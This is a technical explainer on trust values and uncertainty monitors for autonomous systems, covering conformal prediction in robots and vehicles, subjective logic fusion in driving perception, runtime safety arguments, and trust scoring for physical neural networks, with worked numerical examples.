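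The 95% doesn't apply to the system's actions either. With two possible labels, a set that contains both always includes the correct one, so misses occur only on the other inputs. If the system acts on 40% of inputs and has both labels left on the rest, the 5% of misses all fall within that 40%, and up to 12.5% of its actions are wrong. The overall error rate stays at 5% only if whoever handles the deferred cases always gets them right.

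An engineer can also draw an unlucky calibration set. With 99 cases and ε at 0.05, about one set in 40 gives a threshold that keeps the true label less than 90% of the time. Under distribution shift, new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### A fault detector and a behaviour tree

Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues at Vanderbilt University used conformal p-values on a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters (*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, 2021). Once a second, a small neural network receives the thruster commands, the measured thruster speeds and the commanded change of heading. It outputs one of 22 labels for whether the vehicle is healthy and, if not, roughly where and how badly a thruster has lost power.

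A second network converts the same inputs into a point, so that points with the same label lie close together. The nonconformity score of a label is the distance from the new point to the centre of that label's examples, divided by the distance to the nearest other centre. The monitor calculates two trust values from the p-values. Credibility is the p-value of the label that the fault detector chose, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other label. Credibility is high and confidence is low when two labels fit well, and the reverse is true when no label fits.

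The system doesn't require a single surviving label. It accepts the fault detector's output when

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

Stojcsics and colleagues chose the weights that gave the lowest average error along the risk-coverage curve on eight simulated missions. The error rate of accepted outputs therefore depends on how well those missions represent later ones, and no conformal guarantee applies to it. The minus sign is surprising because it lowers trust in an output when rival labels fit badly. It probably helps the system reject inputs that fit no label, but it also lets the system accept ambiguous outputs. For example, if the chosen label and one rival both have a p-value of 0.5, the total is 0.3 and the system accepts the output.

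A behaviour tree then selects the vehicle's actions. Game developers first used these control programs for computer characters. The system runs through the tree from the root at regular intervals. Each leaf checks a condition or carries out an action, then returns success, failure or "still running" to the node above. A sequence node runs its children in order, a selector runs the highest-priority child that applies, and a parallel node runs all its children at once. The nodes share data, such as the battery level and the latest trust values, through a memory called the blackboard.

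On this vehicle, a selector ranks emergency actions above missions, so a low battery interrupts a pipe inspection and the inspection code doesn't need to check the battery. Designers fix the priorities in advance, as in the subsumption architecture, but the conditions can depend on trust values. One monitor checks whether the side sonar's images resemble the training data, much like the taxiing aircraft's confidence monitor. When the images look unfamiliar, the tree slows the vehicle to its minimum speed. If they become even less familiar, it stops using the network's estimate of the pipe's position until the images return to normal.

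Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors of this kind. One rebuilds each image several times, where ALVINN rebuilt it once, and uses the reconstruction error as the nonconformity score. For familiar images the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the monitor checks for too many small ones. It converts each p-value into a factor and multiplies the factors together. In a simplified version the factor is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and less than 1 for any p-value above 0.25. Three p-values of 0.01 give a product of 125, but if only one is that small, the factors for ordinary p-values soon bring the product back down.

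For a mild thruster fault, the tree weakens the opposite thruster to match. For a severe one, it switches both off. If the system rejects the fault detector's output, the vehicle carries on as if healthy until the next reading. The published recall and rejection rates imply these results:

| Rule for accepting an output | Share accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 16% |
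| Network's own probability above 0.99 | 19% | about 4% |
| Credibility and confidence | 87% | 5.5% |

The conformal trust values did far better than the network's own probability at that threshold, though a looser threshold might have narrowed the gap.

Stojcsics and colleagues also simulated 60 missions with a damaged horizontal thruster. The vehicle failed to finish 27 of them without any fault handling and six with it. All six involved a severe fault in a rear thruster. Fault handling also reduced the average distance from the planned path from 5.75 metres to about 1.7. Adjusting the thrusters clearly helped, but the monitor's contribution is unknown because no missions used the fault detector without the monitor.

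### Looking again

A vehicle that ignores a doubtful output and waits a second is relying on its next reading. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, made this explicit in a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Unless exactly one label remains, the classifier takes another camera frame. The car acts on a label only after it has remained in several consecutive frames.

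With ε at 0.017, the set missed the true label for 1.7% of single images, as it should, but for 5.6% of video frames. Frames from one video aren't independent, and the early ones show a small, blurred sign in the distance. The single images may also have been easier, since other frames of the same signs were probably in the training data. Boursinos and Koutsoukos conclude that ε doesn't bound the error rate for sequences.

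Waiting for three or five matching frames lowered the error rate at most settings but delayed the decision. With ε below 0.003, the classifier never reached a decision. If errors were independent, three wrong frames in a row would occur about twice in 10,000 attempts, but neighbouring frames are too similar for their errors to be independent. Another frame helps when the sign is far away, because the car gets closer, but it helps much less when there is a sticker on the sign.

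### KnowNo and the two bowls

A robot can't resolve an ambiguous instruction by looking again. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has the robot ask a person which bowl to use.

A language model first writes four possible next actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo calculates each option's nonconformity score from the probability the model gives its letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend on sentence length. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the person sees them and picks one, or stops the robot if none is right. A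 set is more useful here than a single low trust value because it shows the person the possible actions.

If the person always chooses correctly, the plan goes wrong only when the right option is missing from the set, so the conformal guarantee also applies to the plan. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, KnowNo uses a stricter threshold, chosen so that the promised rate holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 cases drawn. Labelling those cases took one and a half to four hours.

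Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots and compared it with Simple Set, a method that adds options from the most probable down until their total probability passes a limit. They tuned that limit in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Task and target | Method | Plan right | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
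| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen jobs, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets with fewer requests for help than Simple Set's. KnowNo still asked very often, but the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so an ordinary kitchen might need fewer questions. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it failed to carry out some correct plans. The guarantee covers the plan, and it assumes that the robot can execute any action it chooses, that the model has an accurate description of the objects, and that the person answers correctly.

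With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, the guarantee still held and the kitchen plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot had to ask a person for help more often, in 86% of cases. GPT-3.5 favoured some answer letters over others.

### From one decision to a whole task

Sorting food takes several decisions. If each set contains the right action 95% of the time and the misses are independent, all ten sets in a ten-step task contain the right action only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and gives it the score of its worst step. With 99 calibration tasks, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these worst scores. Every set then contains the right action in at least 95% of new tasks. The steps within a task can depend on one another because only the tasks have to be exchangeable.

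Feliren and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, on routes of varying length. They also adjust each score for the navigation model's confidence at that step. The repair handled dependence between steps over 300 random splits of the data, where the share of routes with the right action in every set was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The share fell below the target when the test routes were in buildings missing from the calibration data, although the average over single steps still met it.

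The method also lets an operator set how many actions may remain before the agent asks for help. With a limit of two, if two actions remain, the agent takes the one it rates higher without asking. The agent asks less often, but this weakens the guarantee, because the right action may be the other one in the set.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can perform any action it chooses. The system samples ten possible motions for a robot arm, predicts a video of each result, and has a vision-language model describe the videos. The same kind of model then judges which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one motion remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person steers the arm, and the system learns from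 the correction.

When the task was to place a cup in a bin, people intervened for 6% of steps on average if the robot asked for help when several answers remained. The rate was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked because several copies of its control network disagreed. For inserting a block, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. These rates count a spoken question as a single step, which favours a system that asks questions. Even so, the advantage over a watchful person was small for the block.

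Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 scenarios and have to recalibrate whenever the arm learns from corrections. Their guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what would happen. If the predicted video shows the block sliding into the hole but the real block jams, the system can pick the right description and still fail.

### Models that output movements

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They don't produce a short list of options for a person to choose from, so a monitor has to check each movement as the model produces it.

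In a toy kitchen, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested a conformal threshold on such a model's uncertainty. They calibrated the threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

| Monitor | Steps needing help that it caught | Alarms at such steps | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% | 48% |
| Small learned monitor | 78% | 80% | 89% |

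The conformal threshold met its guarantee, but two thirds of its alarms were unnecessary. The guarantee limits only how often the robot fails to ask for help it needs, so a robot that asked at every step would also meet it. The learned monitor did much better because it used the sequence of uncertainties within each movement instead of one summary number, but it had no guarantee.

A learned score can be combined with a guarantee. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate how far the model's movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted gap exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run whole tasks at each candidate value and count the failures.

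Suppose a robot may fail at most 20% of its tasks. An engineer has ten candidate thresholds and 100 calibration tasks, and accepts a 10% chance of approving any threshold with a higher failure rate. The engineer therefore tests each candidate at the 1% level, dividing the 10% equally among them. If the true failure rate were 20%, the probability of ten or fewer failures would be 0.6%, and the probability of eleven or fewer would be 1.3%, so a threshold passes if it leads to at most ten failures. The robot uses the passing threshold with which it asks for help least often.

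This guarantee covers failure of the whole task, including movements that go wrong, which KnowNo's does not. In simulation, the method met 11 of 12 targets and missed the other by 1.1 percentage points. Results for one of the three models, averaged over four groups of tasks, show the value of a good score:

| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
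| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the model's own uncertainty is high | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the predicted gap is large | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The targets were modest, however. On long tasks, the target for this model was 40%, and the robot reached 42.7% while asking for help at 66% of steps. The "expert" was another trained control model, so the tests did not measure whether a person could cope with so many requests.

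The system stores the expert's corrections in a memory that the model uses, and each update to this memory changes how the robot behaves. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate on new tasks after every update and divide the permitted chance of error among the rounds. If the total is 10% over five rounds, each round gets 2%. The guarantee can hold for all five rounds only if someone supplies new calibration tasks after each update.

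### When conditions change

None of these methods protects a robot that meets conditions its calibration tasks didn't include. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which extends the guarantee to every change within a chosen distance of the calibration data.

One simple measure of distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. If that change is at most 3 percentage points, sets that contained the true label 98% of the time will still contain it at least 95% of the time. With 99 calibration cases, the engineer would use the 98th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 95th. To allow for a change of 5 points, the sets would have to contain the true label 100% of the time beforehand. No finite threshold can guarantee that, so every set would include every label and the robot would always ask for help.

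Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the distance between calibration data and real data small by training a generative model to produce calibration data for the conditions the robot currently observes, such as traffic density. They then add a margin for the difference between generated and real data. In a simulator with other moving agents, their planner had fewer safety violations than one calibrated on a single fixed dataset. But the engineer has to choose the margin, and it may be too small if pedestrians change their behaviour in a way the robot doesn't measure.

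Adaptive methods instead adjust the threshold as errors occur, so they need no limit on how much conditions change. Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee only an average error rate over time. A robot could keep to a 5% error rate over 1,000 decisions and still make all 50 mistakes during the first hour of fog.

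## Subjective logic in driving perception

A car that has rarely driven in fog has little evidence of how well its cameras work there, and a single trust value does not show this. Suppose a detector has found 8 of 8 pedestrians in fog and 89 of 98 in rain. A common way to estimate its success rate is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, which gives 0.90 for both. If the detector then misses the next two pedestrians in each condition, the estimate drops to 0.75 in fog but only to 0.88 in rain.

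Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed in the 1990s, makes the amount of evidence part of the trust value. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* stresses that a belief always belongs to someone, so two observers can hold different opinions about the same statement. An opinion has four parts. Belief b is the support for the statement, disbelief d is the support against it, and uncertainty u is the part that the evidence leaves open. These three add up to 1. The base rate a is the probability that the observer would give the statement without any evidence. The projected probability turns an opinion back into one number:

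P = b + a × u

With r good outcomes and s bad ones, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight W sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a yes-or-no statement. With a base rate of 0.5, the two records look like this:

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
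| 8 of 8 in fog | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 89 of 98 in rain | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution over the true success rate. The chance that this rate is below 80% is about 13% in fog and 0.3% in rain.

Chow's rule uses only the projected probability, so both opinions lead to the same action. The uncertainty matters for other choices, such as whether to collect more data in fog before allowing the car to drive in it.

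### Discounting and fusion

Suppose a camera module and a radar module each form an opinion on whether there is an obstacle ahead. The trust manager also has an opinion about each module's reliability, which it calculates from the module's record. Trust discounting weakens a module's opinion accordingly. If t is the belief that the module is reliable, the discounted opinion is

b′ = tb, d′ = td, u′ = 1 − tb − td

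Everything that b and d lose goes to uncertainty, because a "yes" from an unreliable source is not evidence for "no".

Cumulative fusion then adds up the evidence behind two opinions:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

The formula for d has the same form as the one for b. Suppose the camera module detected the obstacle in all 8 frames and was right in all 18 earlier checks, so its t is 18/20 = 0.9. The radar module detected the obstacle in 6 of 8 scans and was right in all 8 earlier checks, so its t is 0.8.

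| Opinion that there is an obstacle | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Camera, discounted | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Radar | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Radar, discounted | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Both, fused | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.82 |

The discounting rule is controversial. If the camera had detected the obstacle in all 998 frames, discounting by 0.9 would leave an uncertainty of 0.10, about as much as 18 frames would give with full trust. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, call this kind of result counterintuitive and scale the amount of evidence instead. With a factor of 0.9, the 998 frames would count as 898.

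The better rule depends on how the camera fails. Scaling the evidence makes sense if the camera's errors are independent from frame to frame. The original rule is safer if the lens may be dirty, because all 998 frames can then be wrong together, and more frames from the same camera can't rule that out.

A more serious problem is that cumulative fusion is valid only for independent evidence. Suppose two modules analyse the same eight camera frames and each arrives at a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Fusion treats these as 16 frames, so the belief rises to 0.89 and the projected probability to 0.94. A third module using the same frames raises the projected probability to 0.96. A system with a threshold of 0.95 would now act, although the camera has supplied no new evidence. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends towards zero as more opinions are fused.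 Under the fusion formula, this happens whether or not the opinions contain new evidence.

Another operator, averaging fusion, averages the amounts of evidence instead of adding them, and correctly leaves the projected probability at 0.90 here. But if each module uses eight frames and they share only four, they use 12 different frames in total. Cumulative fusion counts these as 16, and averaging fusion counts them as 8.

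### Zadeh's objection

Subjective logic builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which also lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. The theory combines sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their beliefs for every pair of answers, discards the products for pairs that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh objected that the rule gives absurd results when the sources conflict. His example concerned two doctors, but the same numbers can be applied to a car.

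Dempster's rule can assign full belief to an answer that both sensors rated very unlikely. Suppose the camera assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "plastic bag", and the lidar assigns 0.99 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "plastic bag". Only "plastic bag" has support from both, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the bag's value to 1. The combined result therefore leaves no belief that a person is in the road, although each sensor assigned 0.99 to a pedestrian or cyclist.

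Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the inputs are at fault. The camera assigned exactly zero to "cyclist" and the lidar assigned exactly zero to "pedestrian", so if both sensors are fully reliable, the object can only be the bag. That reasoning is correct, but no real sensor deserves that much trust. If the trust manager first discounts both sensors using a reliability of 0.9, the rule gives 0.47 each to the pedestrian and the cyclist and 0.01 to the bag, and leaves 0.05 uncommitted.

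Cumulative fusion gives almost the same numbers after discounting, because it adds the evidence for each answer instead of keeping only what both sources allow. It also needs some uncertainty in every input opinion, because an opinion with none corresponds to infinite evidence and overwhelms all the others. Škorić and colleagues therefore exclude such opinions.

Subjective logic therefore handles Zadeh's example, but only if the designer chooses a suitable fusion operator. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) lists five: cumulative, averaging, weighted, consensus-and-compromise, and belief constraint fusion. Belief constraint fusion is Dempster's rule, so a designer who picks it gets the same counterintuitive answer to Zadeh's example, the bag.

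Cumulative fusion can mislead when sources conflict. Suppose one module has a belief of 0.80 in an obstacle, the other has a disbelief of 0.80, and both have an uncertainty of 0.20. The fused opinion has a belief and a disbelief of 0.44 each, and its uncertainty drops to 0.11. That would be right for a coin that comes up heads half the time, but an obstacle is either there or not, and such strong disagreement suggests that one of the modules is broken. Consensus and compromise fusion would turn the conflict into uncertainty, which represents the situation better, although no fusion operator can work out from the opinions alone which module is wrong.

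### A safety argument that changes while the car drives

Engineers justify the release of a driving function with a safety argument, a tree of claims with test results at the bottom. The argument can become outdated if roads or weather differ from the tests. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) attaches an opinion to each claim and updates that opinion while the function runs.

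The researchers' example is a function that recognises motorway construction sites, specifically its neural network for detecting traffic cones. One claim in the argument is that this network performs well enough. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They added uncertainty by hand because the test data might not represent real roads well.

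A monitor then checks the network in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and as a success otherwise. The monitor converts the two counts into an opinion, and the system fuses this with the opinion about the claim. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second step, which moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief if the window contained violations. As a result, confidence drops immediately after a window with violations but rises only slowly after one without any.

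Suppose the claim rests on 89 successes and 9 failures, and a window has seven clean frames and three violations. The window's disbelief is 3/12 = 0.25. If the second step moves that share of the belief, the evidence changes as follows:

| Step | Successes | Failures | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 89 | 9 | 0.90 |
| After fusion | 96 | 12 | 0.88 |
| After the penalty | 72 | 36 | 0.66 |

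The penalty has turned 24 past successes into failures. It would take another 260 consecutive clean frames to bring the projected probability back to 0.90. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from ordinary Bayesian updating so that the system reacts quickly to danger. But the projected probability then no longer estimates how often the network succeeds, so it works better as an alarm than as the p in Chow's rule.

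### From one claim to the whole argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how opinions move up the tree. Each link has two opinions about the upper claim, one for when the lower claim is true and one for when it is false. If the upper claim needs all of its supporting claims, the system multiplies their opinions. If any one of them is enough, it uses the corresponding rule for "or". If several pieces of evidence concern the same claim, it fuses them.

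In their worked example, a test result has a belief of 0.90. The claim directly above it gets 0.86, the next one 0.82, and the top claim, which also depends on a second branch with a belief of 0.85, gets 0.74. Even if every test result has a belief of 1, the top claim only reaches 0.86, because the links add uncertainty. The example is a useful warning about long arguments, but the amount of belief lost depends on the 0.95 they assumed for each link. They also acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for example when several performance measures come from the same dataset.

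The cone experiment, run in the CARLA driving simulator, updated only the claim about the network's performance, so it didn't test this movement up the tree. In one scenario the network misdetected several cones, probably because some hid others, and belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. A scenario without violations strengthened the belief. A short night drive provided too little data, so the opinion remained uncertain.

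These results show that the update rule behaves as its designers intended. They don't show that a fall in confidence predicts accidents, or that the penalty works better than simply counting successes and failures. The monitor also has three weaknesses:

- It compares the network's output with the true positions of the cones, which the simulator supplies. A real car would need some other way to find out what the network missed.
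- A frame with no cones counts as a success, so an empty road raises confidence in the cone detector.
- A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though the original claim rested on finding about 96% of them.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest several responses to a drop in confidence, such as changing the function's settings, banning it from certain situations, adding human oversight or retraining the network. A response could start when disbelief passes a limit, or when a drop lasts for a minimum time, which would prevent overreaction to a single bad window. They did not test any of these responses. Most would take much longer than braking, so the method would complement a monitor like the one that stops the taxiing aircraft.

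### Monitors for a safety proof

The earlier University of Pennsylvania work on the underwater vehicle also starts from an argument made before release, in this case a mathematical proof of safety. Its monitors give one probability for each assumption, without a separate uncertainty. In return, Ruchkin and colleagues can bound the calibration error of the combined confidence, measured against whether the system actually stays safe:

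calibration error ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

The term e₁ is an upper bound on the chance that a run is safe when the vehicle model can't reproduce it, and e₂ is an upper bound on the chance that a run the model can reproduce is safe when it breaks the assumptions. The term e₃ is the combined monitor's calibration error in judging whether the assumptions hold. If these values were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the combined confidence would differ from the true chance of safety by at most 0.17 on average.

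The first two terms matter because a broken assumption doesn't always cause a failure. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore treat confidence in the assumptions as a lower bound on the chance that the mission will succeed. If the assumptions are much stricter than safety requires, the monitor will raise many alarms on safe runs.

Squaring the product of the two monitors' outputs was also tested as a way to make the combined confidence more cautious. On the underwater vehicle, this cut the largest overestimate of safety in any confidence bin from 0.18 to slightly below zero on average, so the monitor underestimated safety throughout, but the average calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.239. On the car climbing a hill, squaring also raised the average error and barely changed the largest overestimate. Squaring is therefore an unreliable way to add a safety margin.

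These experiments compare confidence with outcomes, which the cone experiment didn't do. The same test could apply to an opinion with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, since its projected probability is an ordinary probability.

### CUBICS and the current situation

A detector's overall success rate can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide driving conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate opinion for each one. They applied this to a neural network that detects objects in BDD100K, a large set of driving images. For people, the results included:

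| Situation | Detected | Missed | Projected probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 0.653 would be badly misleading in fog. The higher uncertainty in the fog row also gives engineers a reason to collect more foggy images before judging how bad the detector is. In a more extreme case, the data contained just one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The raw success rate is 0%, but the opinion has an uncertainty of 0.67 and a projected probability of 0.33.

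When a car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations by probability. If the car estimates a probability of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry one.

This is sensible, but it can distort the records of rare situations. Suppose that on clear days the weather classifier always assigns a probability of 0.5% to fog at dawn. The 4,242 clear daytime cases then add about 21 cases to the foggy record, roughly doubling it, and the projected probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. At 5%, it would reach 0.61, nearly the same as in clear weather, and the uncertainty given by the conversion formula would fall below 0.01, so the wrong estimate would look well supported.

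Herd and colleagues tested mislabelled weather and found that even a little mislabelling visibly raised the estimate for fog. They report that the uncertainty grew as they added mislabelled cases, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The ranking of situations did not change under moderate mislabelling. A ranking is enough to decide where to collect data, but not whether the car may drive in fog.

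Defining more situations would describe the conditions better but leave less evidence for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations. The method also never discards old evidence, so early successes would still count toward trust in a camera as it slowly deteriorates.

### PaTAS and opinions inside a neural network

Both Fraunhofer methods evaluate a network from its results. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) instead carries opinions through the network alongside its normal calculation. It assigns each input and each weight (the learned number that scales an input) an opinion about whether reliable evidence supports it. At each neuron, PaTAS discounts the opinion about each input by the trust in its weight, then fuses the discounted opinions into an opinion about the neuron's output.

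PaTAS uses averaging fusion here because cumulative fusion would create false certainty. Suppose a neuron has 784 inputs, each with a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 after discounting. Cumulative fusion would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.001 simply because there are many inputs.

PaTAS bases its trust in a neuron's weights on how much they are corrected during training. It treats small corrections as evidence that the data support the weights and large corrections as evidence against them, and it also accounts for how trustworthy the labels are. Large corrections can have other causes, such as a training step that is too big, so Ouattara and colleagues don't claim that the trust in a single weight is meaningful by itself.

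The clearest test of PaTAS used handwritten digits rather than road images. The researchers poisoned a third of the training images by adding a small patch in the corner and swapping the labels of sixes and nines. They also gave PaTAS opinions that marked the patch and the affected labels as untrustworthy.

| Test image | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 3 | 98.0% | 0.884 |
| Clean 6 | 97.6% | 0.503 |
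| 6 with the patch | 1.0% | 0.503 |

The low trust in clean sixes helps an engineer detect bad training data for that digit, which accuracy on clean images does not reveal. It is much less useful for deciding whether to act on a single output, because clean and patched sixes get the same trust value. A threshold of 0.6 would reject almost all the wrong answers on patched sixes, but also every correct answer on clean ones.

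PaTAS separated clean and patched images perfectly when it also checked how well each pixel matched the training data. The check achieved this separation by itself, without any opinions from inside the network. On randomly corrupted digits, the check alone had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.972 for the full PaTAS score.

The opinions inside the network were more useful for checking its training. When Ouattara and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, trust dropped from 0.998 to 0.682, while test accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%. With 50% wrong labels, trust was still 0.681, although accuracy had fallen to 82.8%. The trust value could therefore indicate that some labels were wrong, but not how many. Ouattara and colleagues state that this value isn't a probability of being right, so a car would still need a calibrated trust value to decide when to brake.

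## Accepting, rejecting or forwarding outputs in edge computing

PaTAS calculates trust values but leaves the decision about each output to another part of the system. *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (Hariri and Fischer, 2026) describes a single design that does both. The design does all four jobs of a trust manager: it gives each output a trust value, routes doubtful outputs to another computer, combines them there, and either acts or defers.

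The components are physical neural networks, which compute with a material instead of simulating neurons on a digital chip. In a photonic network, overlapping beams of light add up the weighted inputs. Other networks use chemical reactions, mechanical beams that bend, or living nerve cells. Physical networks can sit beside a sensor, which saves the energy needed to convert and move data.

But the weights of such a network are physical properties that change. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) lists some causes: the electrical conductances that store weights in phase-change memory relax over time, temperature shifts photonic circuits, and repeated bending fatigues mechanical ones. The same input can therefore give a different output a month later, even though the software reports a successful run.

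The design divides its work among three layers. The edge layer consists of small computers close to the physical networks, where decisions have to be quick. The fog layer consists of nearby machines that each coordinate several networks. The cloud stores long-term information such as calibration histories. *CP2N2* (Fischer, Hariri and Otte, 2026) describes the control software, called CP²N², which finds a suitable network, runs it and monitors its condition. Hariri and Fischer's trust manager starts when this software returns an output.

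### The edge layer's trust score

The edge computer first turns the output into an evidence record:

r = (v, c, σ, d, t, m, ρ)

Here v is the output value, c its confidence, σ its noise, d the network's drift, t the time of the output, m the kind of signal, and ρ its origin, such as the device and its calibration. Confidence can come from signal strength or from how clearly the output favours one class. Noise is the standard deviation of repeated outputs, divided by the largest the task can accept. Drift is the gap between the network's current and calibrated behaviour, divided by the largest tolerable gap. Both stop at 1. Freshness depends on the output's age Δt and a time constant τ, which is short for fast tasks:

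f = e^(−Δt/τ)

The trust score is a weighted sum:

T = αc + β(1 − σ) + γ(1 − d) + δf

The operator sets the weights, which add up to 1 and are each 0.25 by default. IBM instead fitted Watson's weights to past clues. The edge computer accepts the output if T is at least 0.75, rejects it if T is below 0.35, and forwards it to the fog layer otherwise.

Suppose a chemical network at a water-monitoring station reports a pollutant level of 4.0, with a confidence of 0.8, noise of 0.3 and drift of 0.4. The output is five minutes old and τ is ten minutes, so its freshness is 0.61. The score is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.61) = 0.68, and the edge computer forwards the output. If the drift were 0.1, the score would be 0.75, just enough for the computer to accept the output.

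The score isn't calibrated, so an engineer would have to check it against outputs with known answers before using it in Chow's rule.

If the noise, drift or freshness information is missing, the edge computer forwards the output, whatever its score. The system may record an estimate of the missing information, but it can't accept the output based on that estimate.

### Checking disagreement before fusion

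The fog layer compares outputs only if they concern the same task, use the same kind of signal and fall within a set time window. It then takes their median ṽ and calculates the disagreement:

Δ = (largest |vᵢ − ṽ|) / max(|ṽ|, 1)

If Δ is below a threshold, the fog layer merges the outputs into a weighted average. The weight of source i is

wᵢ = Rᵢ / σᵢ²

where R is a weighted sum of confidence, lack of drift, and freshness. Noise is left out of R because the division already accounts for it. A lower limit on σ keeps a source that reports almost no noise from dominating the average.

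Suppose two other networks measure the same water, R uses equal weights and the disagreement threshold is 0.2:

| Source | Reading | Noise | R | Weight | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 7.4 | 28% |
| Second | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 17.5 | 65% |
| Third | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 7% |

The disagreement is 0.4/4.2, or about 0.10, so the fog layer merges the readings into 4.17. If the third network had reported 7.0, the weighted average would still have looked harmless at 4.35. But the disagreement would have been 0.67, and the system would have triggered another measurement or a recovery action instead. That is the right response because the third network may be broken, or it may be the only one that detected a spill.

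The check misses errors that all three networks share, such as when warm weather pushes their outputs in the same direction. The result can also depend on the units, because the formula never divides by less than 1. Readings of 0.2 and 0.6 milligrams give a disagreement of 0.2, while the same readings in micrograms give 0.5. Because the check uses the largest deviation, adding sources makes fusion rarer. If each source had an independent 5% chance of straying too far, 86% of groups of three would pass but only 60% of groups of ten. Hariri and Fischer also found in their simulations that fusion became rarer as sources were added.

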